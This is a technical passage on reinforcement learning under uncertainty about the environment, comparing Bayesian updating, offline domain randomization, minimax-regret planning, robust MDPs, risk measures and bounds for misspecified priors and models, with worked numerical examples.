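A Bayesian designer updates the starting weights on the data, as the agent would during an episode, and trains the policy on the result. This requires the probability of the recorded data under each environment, which usually can't be calculated for a complicated simulator. *Likelihood-free inference* avoids the calculation, and BayesSim (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) is the best-known example in robotics. It trains a model on simulated episodes to predict a distribution over the simulator's parameters from the system's behaviour. Given recordings from the real robot, the model returns an approximate posterior distribution, from which the designer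 draws the training environments.

This procedure still uses the starting weights. If the recordings contain little information about friction, the posterior stays close to what the designer assumed, including the choice of units.

*Offline domain randomization* instead looks for the distribution under which the recorded data are most probable. *DROPO* (2022) fits a distribution over the simulator's parameters in this way, from data collected in advance, and uses it to train policies that go straight to the real robot. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a version with a normal distribution. For recorded transitions (s_i, a_i, s′_i), it chooses the mean and covariance φ that maximise

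$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[\,T_\xi(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)\,\big]$$

where ξ stands for the simulator's parameters. The average over ξ is inside the sum, so the formula treats every transition as if it came from a newly drawn environment. This is the averaged MDP again. A Bayesian update first multiplies the probabilities of all the transitions within each environment, because they all come from the same one.

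The difference shows up even with two floors, a dry one with a skid probability of 0.1 and a wet one with 0.9. If w is the weight on the wet floor, the averaged skid probability is 0.1 + 0.8w. If a recording of ten brakings contains eight skids, the best fit sets this average to 0.8, so w = 0.875. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights gets odds of 9⁶ to 1 for the wet floor, which leaves the dry floor a weight of about two in a million. Under the fitted distribution, the policy still trains on the dry floor in one episode out of eight, although the recording practically rules it out.

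With less data, the error is in the opposite direction. After a single braking that ends in a skid, the likelihood is highest at w = 1, so the fitted weight on the dry floor becomes zero and stays zero, while the Bayesian weight is still 0.1.

Fickinger and colleagues recognise that the fitted distribution can become too narrow while its centre is still wrong, so their variant, E-DROPO, adds β times the distribution's entropy to the objective. A normal distribution's entropy falls without limit as its variance goes to zero, so any positive β prevents a complete collapse. The designer must choose β, which determines how wide the distribution stays when data are scarce.

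### What the data have to contain

In their main theorem, Fickinger and colleagues prove that as the number of transitions grows, the fitted distribution's mean approaches the real system's parameters and its covariance approaches zero. The basic result is convergence in probability. If the likelihood also changes smoothly enough with the distribution's parameters, the convergence holds with probability one.

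In the limit, the simulator therefore draws the same environment every time, and domain randomization becomes ordinary training on an accurate model. That is the right outcome for a single robot on a single floor. But a company that sends its robots to many sites would learn only the friction at the site where it made the recording. It would need recordings from a representative set of sites to estimate how often each kind of floor occurs.

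The theorem assumes that the real system is in the family, that the search is limited to a bounded set of distributions, and that each recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every distribution in that set. It also assumes that transitions are independent, which consecutive steps of an episode are not, since each starts where the last one ended.

The most restrictive assumption may be *identifiability*, which requires that the real transition probabilities can be reproduced only by putting all the weight on the true environment. If the family also includes a third floor, on which braking causes a skid half the time, then putting all the weight on that floor gives the same prediction for each separate braking as splitting the weight equally between the dry and wet floors. The objective can't distinguish between these two weightings, however long the recording is. They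 call for different policies, though, because an agent that is certain it's on the third floor has nothing to learn from a test. A Bayesian update would separate them easily, because over a long series, braking would almost never cause a skid on the dry floor, almost always cause one on the wet floor, and cause one about half the time on the third.

Fickinger and colleagues also prove a weaker result without this assumption. The fitted distribution then converges to the set of distributions that explain the recorded kind of data equally well, so the result's usefulness depends on that set. If the old controller in the safe-or-risky problem always chose the safe option, the recording is equally probable under every possible weighting. The optimiser may then return any weighting, including one that gives the good environment less than 1/11, in which case the new policy would never test the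 risky option either. The Bayesian update leaves the starting weights at 1/2, so the policy does test the risky option.

The data should therefore include the actions whose effects are in doubt, but people often use recorded data to avoid trying those actions on real hardware.

### Fitted and equal weights compared

If the fitted distribution gives the real environment a weight w, the lemma for general weights bounds the gap by C/w, compared with MC for equal weights. When w is at least 1/2, this bound is at most 2C, so a constant replaces the factor M. Fickinger and colleagues use this to claim guarantees up to M times better. Leaving out D and δ, the order of the bound falls from M³ log(MH) to M² log(MH) for separated environments, and from √(M³H log(MH)) to √(MH log(MH)) without separation.

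The improvement holds once there is enough data, but the paper doesn't calculate how much is enough. The comparison is also between upper bounds on the gaps, not the gaps themselves. A later version of the paper, titled *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, omits the comparison.

One can get a stronger bound when w is close to 1, by using the real environment's own best policy as the reference policy in the lemma. Its gap is zero in the real environment and at most H in the others if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so

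$$\mathrm{Gap}_m(\pi^*) \le \frac{(1-w)\,H}{w}$$

In the example with fifty floors and a pit, where C is 1 and H is 49, equal weights gave a bound of 50. If the data raise the weight of the floor with the pit to 1/2, the original lemma gives a bound of 2. At a weight of 0.99, the new bound is about 0.5, which is smaller than the cost of looking first. If misleading data lower the weight of the floor with the pit, both bounds increase, and the fitted policy can do worse than the policy for equal weights.

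The later version has a different bound, which covers a policy trained in the averaged MDP but not the optimal policy for the latent MDP. The gap in the real environment is at most the policy's gap in training plus 2H²Δ, where H is the number of steps and Δ is the largest total variation distance between the fitted transition probabilities and the real ones. (The factor is 4 in the theorem, but the proof gives 2.) For 100 steps, the bound is informative only if Δ is below 0.005.

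The experimental evidence is more favourable to fitting, though it comes mostly from the people who developed the methods. Fickinger and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which *DROPO* transferred to new systems better than BayesSim and uniform randomization. Their own experiment is narrower and compares how accurately *DROPO* and E-DROPO estimate four unknown masses from recorded episodes of a simulated arm lifting an object. With 20 episodes, the distance between the estimated and true masses was 6.19 kg for *DROPO* and 1.44 kg for E-DROPO. With 40 episodes, it was 3.35 kg and 2.28 kg. E-DROPO was closer both times, but its error increased with more data, which suggests that chance plays a large part in these figures.

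The experiment also can't show that fitted weights are better than equal weights. The search range for each mass runs from 20% below the true value to 20% above it, so a uniform distribution over the range is already centred on the true value. Fitting did make the distribution narrower. For the heaviest part, which weighs 167 kg, the standard deviation was between 6 and 8 kg, compared with 19 kg for the uniform distribution. But the experiment reports only the estimated masses, not whether a policy trained on the narrower distribution lifts the object more reliably.

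## Planning against the worst case instead of the average

A policy that is best on average can have a large gap in an environment with little weight, whether the weights are equal or fitted to data. A designer with one robot and no confidence in any particular weights may prefer a policy that does reasonably well in every environment of the family. The designer could choose the policy with the highest worst-case value or the one with the smallest worst-case gap. In the safe-or-risky problem, the first policy never tests the risky option, while the second nearly always does.

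### Three objectives for one family

The objective so far has been the weighted average value. Two common alternatives use no weights at all. One maximises the *worst-case value*, the lowest value the policy has in any environment of the family. The other, *minimax regret*, minimises the largest gap:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{m} V_m(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\pi}\,\max_{m} \mathrm{Gap}_m(\pi)$$

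Suppose the agent in the ten-step problem tests the risky option at the first step with probability p, and otherwise plays safe for the whole episode. Its value is 5 + 5p in the good environment and 5 − 0.5p in the bad one. The average under equal weights is 5 + 2.25p, which is highest if the agent always tests. The worst-case value is 5 − 0.5p, which is highest if it never tests. The gap between the agent's value and the best possible value is 5(1 − p) in the good environment and 0.5p in the bad one. The larger gap is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 10/11.

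| Objective | Chance of testing | Value, good | Value, bad | Average, equal weights | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average under equal weights | 1 | 10 | 4.5 | 7.25 | 0.5 |
| Best worst-case value | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Minimax regret | 10/11 | 9.55 | 4.55 | 7.05 | 0.45 |

The second policy gives up 5 in the good environment to avoid losing 0.5 in the bad one. The bad environment never has the higher value, so gains in the good one don't change the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case where the family includes an environment with only zero rewards, all policies have the same worst-case value, so the objective can't distinguish between them. They use the gap instead. In the zero-reward environment the gap is zero for every policy, so that environment doesn't affect the choice.

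The worst-case value is still the natural objective when the agent has to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a robot that must get to a charger before its battery runs out. If the robot doesn't get there in time, it has failed, even if no other policy would have succeeded.

A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change how it ranks the existing ones, because each gap is measured against the best option available in that environment. If the delivery robot can't test the floor or randomise, driving fast has gaps of 0 on the dry floor and 4 on the wet one, and driving slowly has gaps of 3 and 0, so minimax regret selects driving slowly. Adding racing tyres that would earn 14 on the dry floor and 0 on the wet one raises the best dry value from 10 to 14. Driving fast then has gaps of 4 and 4, driving slowly 7 and 0, and the racing tyres 0 and 6. Minimax regret now selects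 driving fast, although the robot doesn't use the new tyres. Ranking by average or worst-case value would leave the two old policies in the same order as before.

### The weights behind a minimax policy

Minimax regret doesn't mention weights, but the policy it selects is often the best one for some particular weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for a finite family with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed finite horizon, provided the agent may randomise. Under these conditions,

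$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{m}\,\mathrm{Gap}_m(\pi) \;=\; \max_{w}\,\min_{\pi}\,\sum_{m} w_m\,\mathrm{Gap}_m(\pi)$$

We can read this as a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent called nature. On the left, the agent first commits to a policy, and nature then picks the environment where that policy has its largest gap. On the right, nature first commits to weights, and the agent then picks the best policy for them. Moving second is an advantage, so the right side can't be larger than the left. By the *minimax theorem*, the two sides are equal.

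The proof treats the problem as a finite zero-sum game. There are finitely many deterministic history-dependent policies, and every randomised policy is equivalent to a mixture of them. The average gap is linear in the mixture and linear in the weights, which is what the standard theorem for such games requires. (Rewards in the safe-or-risky problem are not known in advance, but they take only a few values, so the number of possible histories is still finite and the argument still works.)

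The weights that attain the maximum on the right are a *worst-case prior*. Under these weights, the minimax policy's average gap is at most its largest gap. By the theorem, that largest gap equals the smallest average gap any policy can have under the same weights, so the minimax policy is optimal for the worst-case prior.

In the example, let w be the weight on the good environment. The average gap is 0.5(1 − w) for testing at once and 5w for never testing. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at w = 1/11, where both are 5/11. At this weight, testing later has a larger average gap, so every policy has an average gap of at least 5/11. A policy's largest gap is at least as big as its average gap, so no policy can improve on the mixture in the table.

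The worst-case prior is the threshold at which a test becomes worthwhile. In an episode of H steps, it puts a weight of 1/(H + 1) on the good environment, and the minimax policy tests with probability H/(H + 1). This prior therefore moves further from equal weights as the episode gets longer.

Equal weights can be a worst-case prior when the family is symmetric. In the problem with ten doors and a hundred steps, no environment is harder than another, so nature can't do better than equal weights. In the delivery robot's problem, with the three original policies, testing the floor has a gap of 1 on each floor, and any weight between 1/3 and 3/4 on the dry floor gives a worst-case prior. In the problem with fifty floors and a pit, looking first is the minimax policy, and it is optimal for any weight from 1/49 to 48/49 on the fiftieth floor. Equal weights put 1/50 there, just below this range,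 which is why they led to a gap of 49.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a policy can be optimal for the worst-case prior without being a minimax policy, so the converse of the theorem is false. At a weight of 1/11, always testing and never testing are both optimal, but their largest gaps are 0.5 and 5. An ordinary planner given the worst-case prior will return one of these policies, depending on how it breaks ties. Likewise, always choosing the first door is optimal under equal weights, but choosing at random has a smaller largest gap.

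The theorem holds only if the agent can randomise. In the safe-or-risky problem, deterministic policies can reduce the largest gap only to 0.5, while the right side of the equation is still 5/11, so equality fails. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that equality generally fails for deterministic policies. They leave open whether equality holds for an uncountable family of priors.

### Computing the worst-case weights

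In their earlier work, Androulakis and Dimitrakakis adapted an algorithm that keeps a weight for every *policy*. In each round, the agent picks a policy at random according to these weights, and nature answers with the prior that is worst for the current mixture. The algorithm then computes the value of every policy under that prior and raises the weights of those that did well. With N policies whose values can be computed exactly, the total shortfall after K rounds, compared with the best fixed mixture, is at most

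$$2\sqrt{K\log N}$$

The average shortfall per round therefore goes to zero, but the number of policies can make the algorithm impractical. A five-step problem with two actions and two possible outcomes per step has 31 decision points, and therefore 2³¹, or about two billion, deterministic policies. The logarithm of that number is only about 21, but the algorithm has to evaluate every policy in every round. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis conclude that the approach seems feasible for small problems but that there doesn't appear to be a useful procedure for larger ones.

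For finite families, Kleine Buening and colleagues search over the weights with a *cutting-plane* algorithm, which avoids listing the policies. It picks weights near the centre of the region still under consideration, computes the optimal policy for them, and records that policy's gap in each environment. Any weights that would give this policy a smaller average gap than the current ones can't be the worst-case prior, so the algorithm discards them.

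With two environments, the method repeatedly halves the interval of possible weights on the good environment. At equal weights in the safe-or-risky problem, the optimal policy tests and has gaps of 0 in the good environment and 0.5 in the bad one. More weight on the good environment would reduce this policy's average gap, which rules out every weight above 1/2. The optimal policy also tests at 1/4 and 1/8, which rules out everything above 1/8. At 1/16 it never tests, and its gaps are 5 and 0, which rules out everything below 1/16. The remaining interval, from 1/16 to 1/8, contains the worst-case weight, 1/11. With more environments, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining region with high probability. The method needs a planner that can find the optimal policy for any weights, which limits it to short horizons or small families.

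For larger problems, the method alternates two small updates. One changes the policy to reduce its average gap under the current weights. The other changes the weights to increase that average, by raising each environment's weight in proportion to its current gap and then rescaling. For a finite family of environments and a policy with a separate setting for every history, this provably approaches a point where small changes bring no further improvement. There is no such guarantee for the neural networks or continuous families that people would want to use it on.

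They compared the results with uniform priors in three settings. In the simplest, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown success rates, and each successive reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Within a standard class of priors, they found that the worst one gives each success rate roughly a Beta(0.8, 0.8) distribution, which is close to uniform. It puts about 13% of the probability on success rates below 0.1, compared with 10% under a uniform distribution.

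In the next setting, the researchers generated five sets of 16 small environments with random transition probabilities. The minimax policy had a clearly smaller worst-case regret than the optimal policy for the uniform prior. The direction of this result was expected, since no policy can have a smaller worst-case regret than the minimax policy. The last setting is more informative because the theory doesn't guarantee the outcome. Its environments had five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, and their transition probabilities could take any values. The researchers trained an approximate minimax policy and tested it on six priors, alongside policies trained for the uniform and the worst-case prior. The approximate minimax policy was the most robust of the three over all six priors taken together.

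### Robust MDPs and the value of learning

Much of the research on worst-case planning uses a different model, the *robust MDP*. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) describes it as planning for the worst transition probabilities in a set of plausible ones. Researchers usually assume that the probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states, a property called *rectangularity*. This makes planning much easier than in a latent MDP, because one can work backwards over the observed states and choose the best action in each against the worst probabilities there. The best policy needs no memory, and for a fixed discount factor it can be found in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

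This convenience comes from removing anything the agent could learn. If nature chooses the friction under each floor tile separately, a skid on one tile gives the robot no information about the next, so it can't infer that the whole floor is wet.

A problem with two levers shows how much this can reduce the agent's reward. In one environment the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever 0, and in the other it is the reverse. If the environment is fixed, the agent can pull a lever at random, then keep pulling it if it gave 1 and switch if it gave 0. Its total reward over ten steps is 10 or 9 with equal probability, so its value is 9.5 in both environments. If nature can choose a new environment at every step, past results don't help the agent predict which lever will give 1 next. Its best policy is then to flip a coin each time, for an expected total of 5.

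Learning doesn't always help, even when the environment is fixed. Results for robust MDPs usually assume that the set of probabilities is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. For the levers, this adds an environment where each lever gives a reward half the time. No policy averages more than 5 there, so the worst-case value falls back to 5 even if the environment never changes. In discounted problems with rectangular convex sets, Benyamine and colleagues find that the same memoryless policy is optimal whether the environment is *static* (drawn once) or *resampled* (drawn again at every step).

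The two assumptions give different average values. In one of their examples, a process earns 1 per step and continues after each step with probability X, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. The average value is 2 log 2, or about 1.386, if X is static and 4/3, or about 1.333, if X is resampled. The static value is higher because a process that has lasted several steps probably has a high X and is likely to continue. A Bellman equation over the observed states can't represent this. If the next state's value is set to 1.386, the equation gives 1.347 for the current state instead of 1.386.

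Benyamine and colleagues then ask which objectives allow planning over the observed states alone. They consider objectives that depend only on how a policy's value is distributed over the environments, and that never decrease when the policy does better in some environments and no worse in the rest. If the environment is static, only the worst case and the best case allow this kind of planning. If it is resampled, the average does too. Percentiles and averages over the worst few environments don't allow it under either assumption.

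So a designer who wants fast planning over states has to be completely pessimistic, be completely optimistic or assume that the environment keeps changing. The result shows that an agent still needs its belief when the designer replaces the average with a milder form of caution. The agent can still plan over a larger state that combines the observed state with its belief.

### Between the average and the worst case

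Milder caution can be useful when the designer trusts the starting weights somewhat but not fully. Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, apply two *risk measures* to the differences between environments. They work with costs, so high numbers are bad.

The *average value at risk* is the average cost over the worst share q of the starting weight. It equals the average cost under the most pessimistic prior that multiplies no starting weight by more than 1/q. For q = 1 this is the ordinary average. Once q is no larger than the smallest weight, it is the worst case. The *entropic risk measure* allows any prior μ but charges for its distance from the starting weights w:

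$$\max_{\mu}\Big\{\sum_m \mu_m\,C_m(\pi) - \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_m \mu_m \log\frac{\mu_m}{w_m}\Big\}$$

C_m(π) is the policy's cost in environment m. γ sets the degree of caution, from the ordinary average as γ approaches zero to the worst case as γ grows without limit. A version of the minimax theorem applies to both measures, even with continuous parameters such as friction, if costs and transition probabilities vary continuously and the sets of parameters and actions are compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary numerical parameters). The best cautious policy is then also optimal for an ordinary Bayesian agent with a more pessimistic prior.

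In one example, a statistician has to decide whether the success rate of a series of trials is 1/3 or 2/3. Each observation costs 1 and a wrong decision costs 10. She starts with a weight of 0.1 on 1/3. With γ = 0.1, she plans as if that weight were 0.232. She decides on 2/3 immediately at either weight, because an observation is worthwhile only for weights between 13/30 and 17/30. With the average value at risk, she takes an observation only if she looks at the worst 23% of the weight or less.

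Caution moves her prior towards equal weights because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Bäuerle and Rieder observe this shift throughout the example, but it isn't a general rule. In the safe-or-risky problem with equal starting weights, caution about the value moves weight to the bad environment. The agent still tests if it averages over the worst 55% of the weight or more, and never tests if it averages over less. If the designer applies the same measure to the gap, the policy also changes at 55%, but only from always testing to testing with probability 10/11.

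This last case also contradicts their conclusion that a deterministic policy is always good enough. At q = 0.5, the measure equals the largest gap, which is at least 0.5 for every deterministic policy and 5/11 for the mixture. Their proof selects a deterministic policy that is optimal for the pessimistic prior, but at a weight of 1/11, never testing is also optimal for that prior.

Another compromise is to specify a set of priors and plan for the worst prior in it. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis suggest using all priors under which the expected value of a statistic matches its observed value. A clinic might know the average response rate among its patients but not how the rate varies between groups. In the safe-or-risky problem, a designer might say only that the weight on the good environment is between 0.2 and 0.6. Testing is optimal for every weight in this range, so the designer doesn't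 need to choose a single weight. A range of 0.05 to 0.3 includes the threshold of 1/11, so the choice of objective matters again. Minimising the largest average gap over this range leads to testing with probability 10/11, while maximising the lowest average value leads to never testing.

Another approach keeps the worst-case value and the fixed environment but gives the agent a small memory instead of a full belief. Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) describes such a method for *hidden-model POMDPs*, in which the agent knows neither the environment nor its exact state within it. The algorithm finds the environment in which the current controller does worst, adjusts the controller to do better there, and repeats. It searches for that environment with formal verification tools, which lets it handle families of more than a hundred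 thousand environments. In one test, a robot had to reach a goal without knowing where a rock blocked the way, and a controller with only two memory states was nearly optimal. The controllers were also more robust than several alternatives in environments not used in training. All of the tests were simulations with discrete states, and, as with any worst-case value, a single hopeless environment in the family can dominate the search.

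### Training on the environments with the largest gaps

Domain randomization can also target the worst case by letting an adversary choose the training environments. In *unsupervised environment design*, the adversary looks for environments where the current policy has high regret, meaning its return is far below the best achievable, and the policy trains on them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, credit this regret-based form to Dennis and colleagues (2020). If the adversary and the policy reach an equilibrium, the policy minimizes its maximum regret, which makes it a minimax-regret policy.

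The adversary needs to know the gap, which depends on the best value attainable in each environment. That value is usually unknown, so practical methods estimate the gap, for example by comparing the agent's highest return so far in an environment with its current expected return there.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested how accurate these estimates are. Their simulated robots navigate mazes using a laser range finder that detects only what is nearby. They collected 2,500 mazes, spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty for a trained agent, and compared the estimated gap in each maze with the agent's success rate. One common estimate rose slightly with the success rate, although the true gap falls as the agent gets better. The other was so noisy that it was often high for mazes the agent had already mastered. Much of the training therefore took place in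 mazes where the agent had little left to learn.

This helps explain why plain random sampling was hard to beat. When four robots had to navigate together, none of the existing regret-based methods did better than domain randomization. With one robot, all methods had similar average success rates across the whole range of mazes and differed mainly on the hardest ones. To measure this difference, the researchers ran each policy on 10,000 solvable mazes and then retested it on those where it had done worst.

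The objective worked better with a more accurate measure of the gap. For the single robot, Rutherford and colleagues also trained a policy only on solvable mazes, giving priority to those with the highest failure rate, which is close to the true gap. This policy did much better on the hardest mazes than the methods that used estimated gaps. The same score gave poor results when unsolvable mazes were included, because an unsolvable maze has a failure rate of 100% but a gap of zero.

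Their own method scores each maze by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves it, instead of estimating the gap. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. By default, the method samples 5,000 random mazes, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and draws half of the training mazes from these and half at random. It matched the policy trained on nearly exact gaps and outperformed the existing methods on the hardest mazes. But it has no minimax guarantee. A solvable maze where the agent always fails has the largest possible gap but a score of zero, so it can enter training only through the random half.

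Random sampling does worse when the environments that matter are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this through *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one. In their main example, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always goes to that corner earns almost as much as one that goes to the cheese. The two goals lead to different behavior only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

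Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of the training mazes distinguishes the goals, and that training stops within ε of the best average return. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in the distinguishing mazes and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with this policy. If training instead brings the largest gap across mazes within ε of its minimum, the mouse loses at most ε in every maze, however rare.

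This second guarantee relies on the mouse seeing the whole maze, which allows a single policy to have zero gap in every maze. In a latent MDP the agent can't see which environment it is in, so ε is added to a gap that no policy can avoid, such as 5/11 in the safe-or-risky problem. Because the mouse sees the maze, a policy that exactly maximised the average would also go to the cheese in every training maze, even if the cheese was almost always in the corner. The small weight on mazes with the cheese elsewhere therefore does harm only when training is imperfect. This is the same effect that multiplied the training shortfall by M in the guarantee for equal weights.

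The experiments used three kinds of grid world and varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The first kind had the cheese in the corner, the second usually had the cheese on a dish, and the third required the mouse to collect keys to open chests. Training mazes of the third kind usually had few keys and many chests, so a mouse could learn to collect keys for their own sake. The researchers then tested each policy on distinguishing mazes only.

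With domain randomization, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key problems until about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing, but 1% was enough in the dish problem. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner problem. The most advanced one, which also makes small random edits to its stored mazes, succeeded in all three problems at every share of distinguishing mazes above zero when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each maze.

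The same method did worse than domain randomization in the key problem when it used estimated returns. The distinguishing mazes in that problem have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return by chance. The estimate of the best return is then too low, and the agent seems to have already mastered the mazes with the largest gaps.

An adversary that only reuses mazes from the training distribution also can't find a kind of maze that never occurs in it. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing mazes, the method that edits mazes could still prevent goal misgeneralization, but only if its edits could produce distinguishing mazes, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

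## When the family or the weights are wrong

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the starting weights are correct, the environment models are exact and one of them is the real environment. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, wrong weights reduce the total reward by at most an amount proportional to the episode length H, while small errors in the models can reduce it by an amount proportional to H². If the real environment is missing from the family, the agent can wrongly become certain that one of the models is correct.

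### Planning with the wrong weights

Suppose the environments occur with frequencies w, but the designer plans with weights w′. Let V_w(π) be the average value of policy π under w. Every environment's value lies between 0 and H, so replacing w by w′ changes any policy's average by at most H times the total variation distance between them, TV(w, w′), which is half the sum of the absolute differences in weight. If π is the best policy for w and π′ the best for w′, then

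$$V_w(\pi)-V_w(\pi') = \big[V_w(\pi)-V_{w'}(\pi)\big]+\big[V_{w'}(\pi)-V_{w'}(\pi')\big]+\big[V_{w'}(\pi')-V_w(\pi')\big] \le 2H\,\mathrm{TV}(w,w')$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π′ is the best policy for w′. Each of the others is at most H·TV(w, w′).

For example, equal weights over the engineer's 21 simulators of the ten-step safe-or-risky problem put only 1/21 on the good environment, so the agent never tests the risky option. If half of the real episodes come from the good environment, the total variation distance is 1/2 − 1/21, or about 0.45, and the bound on the loss is about 9. The actual loss is 7.25 − 5 = 2.25.

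The bound is loose here because it allows for two policies whose values differ by as much as 10 in each environment, in opposite directions, while testing and playing safe differ by only 5 in the good environment and 0.5 in the bad one. The loss is zero whenever w and w′ lie on the same side of the threshold of 1/11. For example, an agent that plans with 0.1 instead of 1/2 still tests at once and loses nothing, although the bound is 8.

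When choices are irreversible, the loss can come close to the bound. In the problem with doors, suppose there are only two doors, the second is always the right one, and the designer gives slightly more than half the weight to the first. The bound is then slightly above H, and the loss is H − 2.

If there is only one real environment, its true weight is 1, and the bound becomes 2H(1 − w′_m). This is above H, and therefore useless, whenever the designer gave that environment less than half the weight. The inequality is mainly useful when the weights represent frequencies that the designer has estimated fairly well.

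### Wrong weights in posterior sampling

The derivation relies on π′ being optimal for the weights the designer used. Many agents use a simpler rule, such as posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare this rule under a wrong prior with the same rule under the right one. When average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two expected totals differ by at most

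$$2H^2\,\mathrm{TV}(w,w')$$

The extra factor of H arises because, at each step, the wrong prior may lead the agent to draw a different environment and take a different action. The chance of this is at most 2·TV(w, w′) per step, and so at most 2H·TV(w, w′) over the episode. Once the actions differ, the agent can lose up to H.

The bound of 2·TV(w, w′) per step is surprising because one observation can move two similar beliefs far apart. Suppose one agent gives the good environment a weight of 0.001 and another gives it 0.0001, and the risky option always pays in the good environment but only once in a thousand trials in the bad one. After a payoff, the agents' weights on the good environment rise to 0.50 and 0.09. But under the first agent's initial weights, the probability of a payoff is only 0.002. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such observations are always rare enough to keep the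 expected distance between the two beliefs within twice the initial distance.

Their result covers any rule whose action probabilities change by at most n times a small change in the belief, and the bound is then n times as large. One such rule draws n environments and takes the action that looks best in any of them. For this rule, they construct pairs of priors whose difference in reward is about nH²·TV/2, so the upper bound is too large by at most a factor of about four in the worst case. The construction needs a long episode, many more options than steps, and a very small error in the prior.

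The Bayes-optimal policy switches from never testing to always testing when the weight crosses 1/11, so it is not a rule of this kind. It still has the better bound of 2H·TV, because it switches only where the two policies are equally good under the weights it uses.

When the agent faces many episodes, it can use the early ones to estimate the weights. Simchowitz and colleagues show that two observations per episode can be enough, because comparing them separates the variation between environments from ordinary noise. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the error. Doubling H quadruples the bound, so keeping the bound constant takes sixteen times as many episodes.

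In one simulation, an agent chose among six options for ten steps, and the payoffs within each group of three options were strongly correlated. An agent that estimated only the average payoffs levelled off well below one that knew the true prior. An agent that also estimated the correlations nearly matched the one that knew the prior after 5,000 episodes of exploration, not counting the reward lost while exploring.

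### Errors in the environment models

Now suppose that the weights are right but the models are slightly off. For every state and action, let the probabilities of the next state and reward in the model be within ε of the real ones in total variation. The *simulation lemma* bounds the difference in any policy's value between the model and reality:

$$\big|V_{\text{real}}(\pi)-V_{\text{model}}(\pi)\big| \le \varepsilon\,\big[H+(H-1)+\dots+1\big] = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

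We can see why by running the real environment and the model side by side, using the same random numbers as far as possible. At each step, their outcomes differ with probability at most ε. If they first differ at step t, the policy can gain or lose at most the H − t + 1 units of reward that remain.

The argument also works for a history-dependent policy. Until the two runs differ, they share the same history, so the policy chooses its actions with the same probabilities in both. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this by working backwards over whole histories instead of states. Its bound also covers errors in the initial state and in the reward function. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with H, but the bound doesn't depend on that number, because the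 proof compares only the probabilities of the next outcome.

In some problems, the error nearly reaches the bound. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1 at every step, but in reality each step has a 1% chance of ending all rewards from that step on. Over ten steps the policy earns 9.47 on average instead of 10, so the error is 0.53, and the bound is 0.55. If the same failure removed only one step's reward, the error would be 0.1.

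A policy with memory can keep losing reward after a surprise that was harmless in itself, even when the environment recovers at once. A single misleading reward may lead the agent to misidentify its environment and act on that mistake for the rest of the episode.

If every model in the family has an error of at most ε, the policy that is optimal for the models falls short of the truly optimal one by at most εH(H + 1) over H steps. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 1.1 for ten steps and 101 for a hundred steps, and the latter is more than the agent could earn.

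### An environment the family doesn't contain

In the safe-or-risky problem, suppose the risky option really gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 at each step, but the agent still believes it always gives 1 or always gives 0. Taking the risky option throughout would earn 8 on average over ten steps, and no policy can do better.

The agent tries the risky option and continues as long as it pays. If the first trial gives 0, the agent concludes that it is in the bad environment. If a 0 comes after a 1, both environments are impossible, and Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. Suppose the agent plays safe in this case too. With n steps left and no zeros so far, it then expects to earn

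$$V_n = 0.8\,(1+V_{n-1}) + 0.2 \times 0.5\,(n-1), \qquad V_0=0$$

in the real environment. For ten steps this gives 6.34, a gap of 1.66. For a hundred steps the agent earns about 51.5 out of a possible 80, because it gives up after five trials on average however long the episode is.

Models that never give an outcome zero probability avoid the division by zero, but the belief can still go wrong. Let q(x) be the real probability of an outcome x and p_i(x) its probability in environment i. On average, each observation changes the log odds of environment i against environment j by

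$$\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_j(x)} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_j)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly p predicts outcomes drawn from q. The belief therefore shifts towards the member of the family that best predicts the observed data, and with enough data that member's weight approaches 1.

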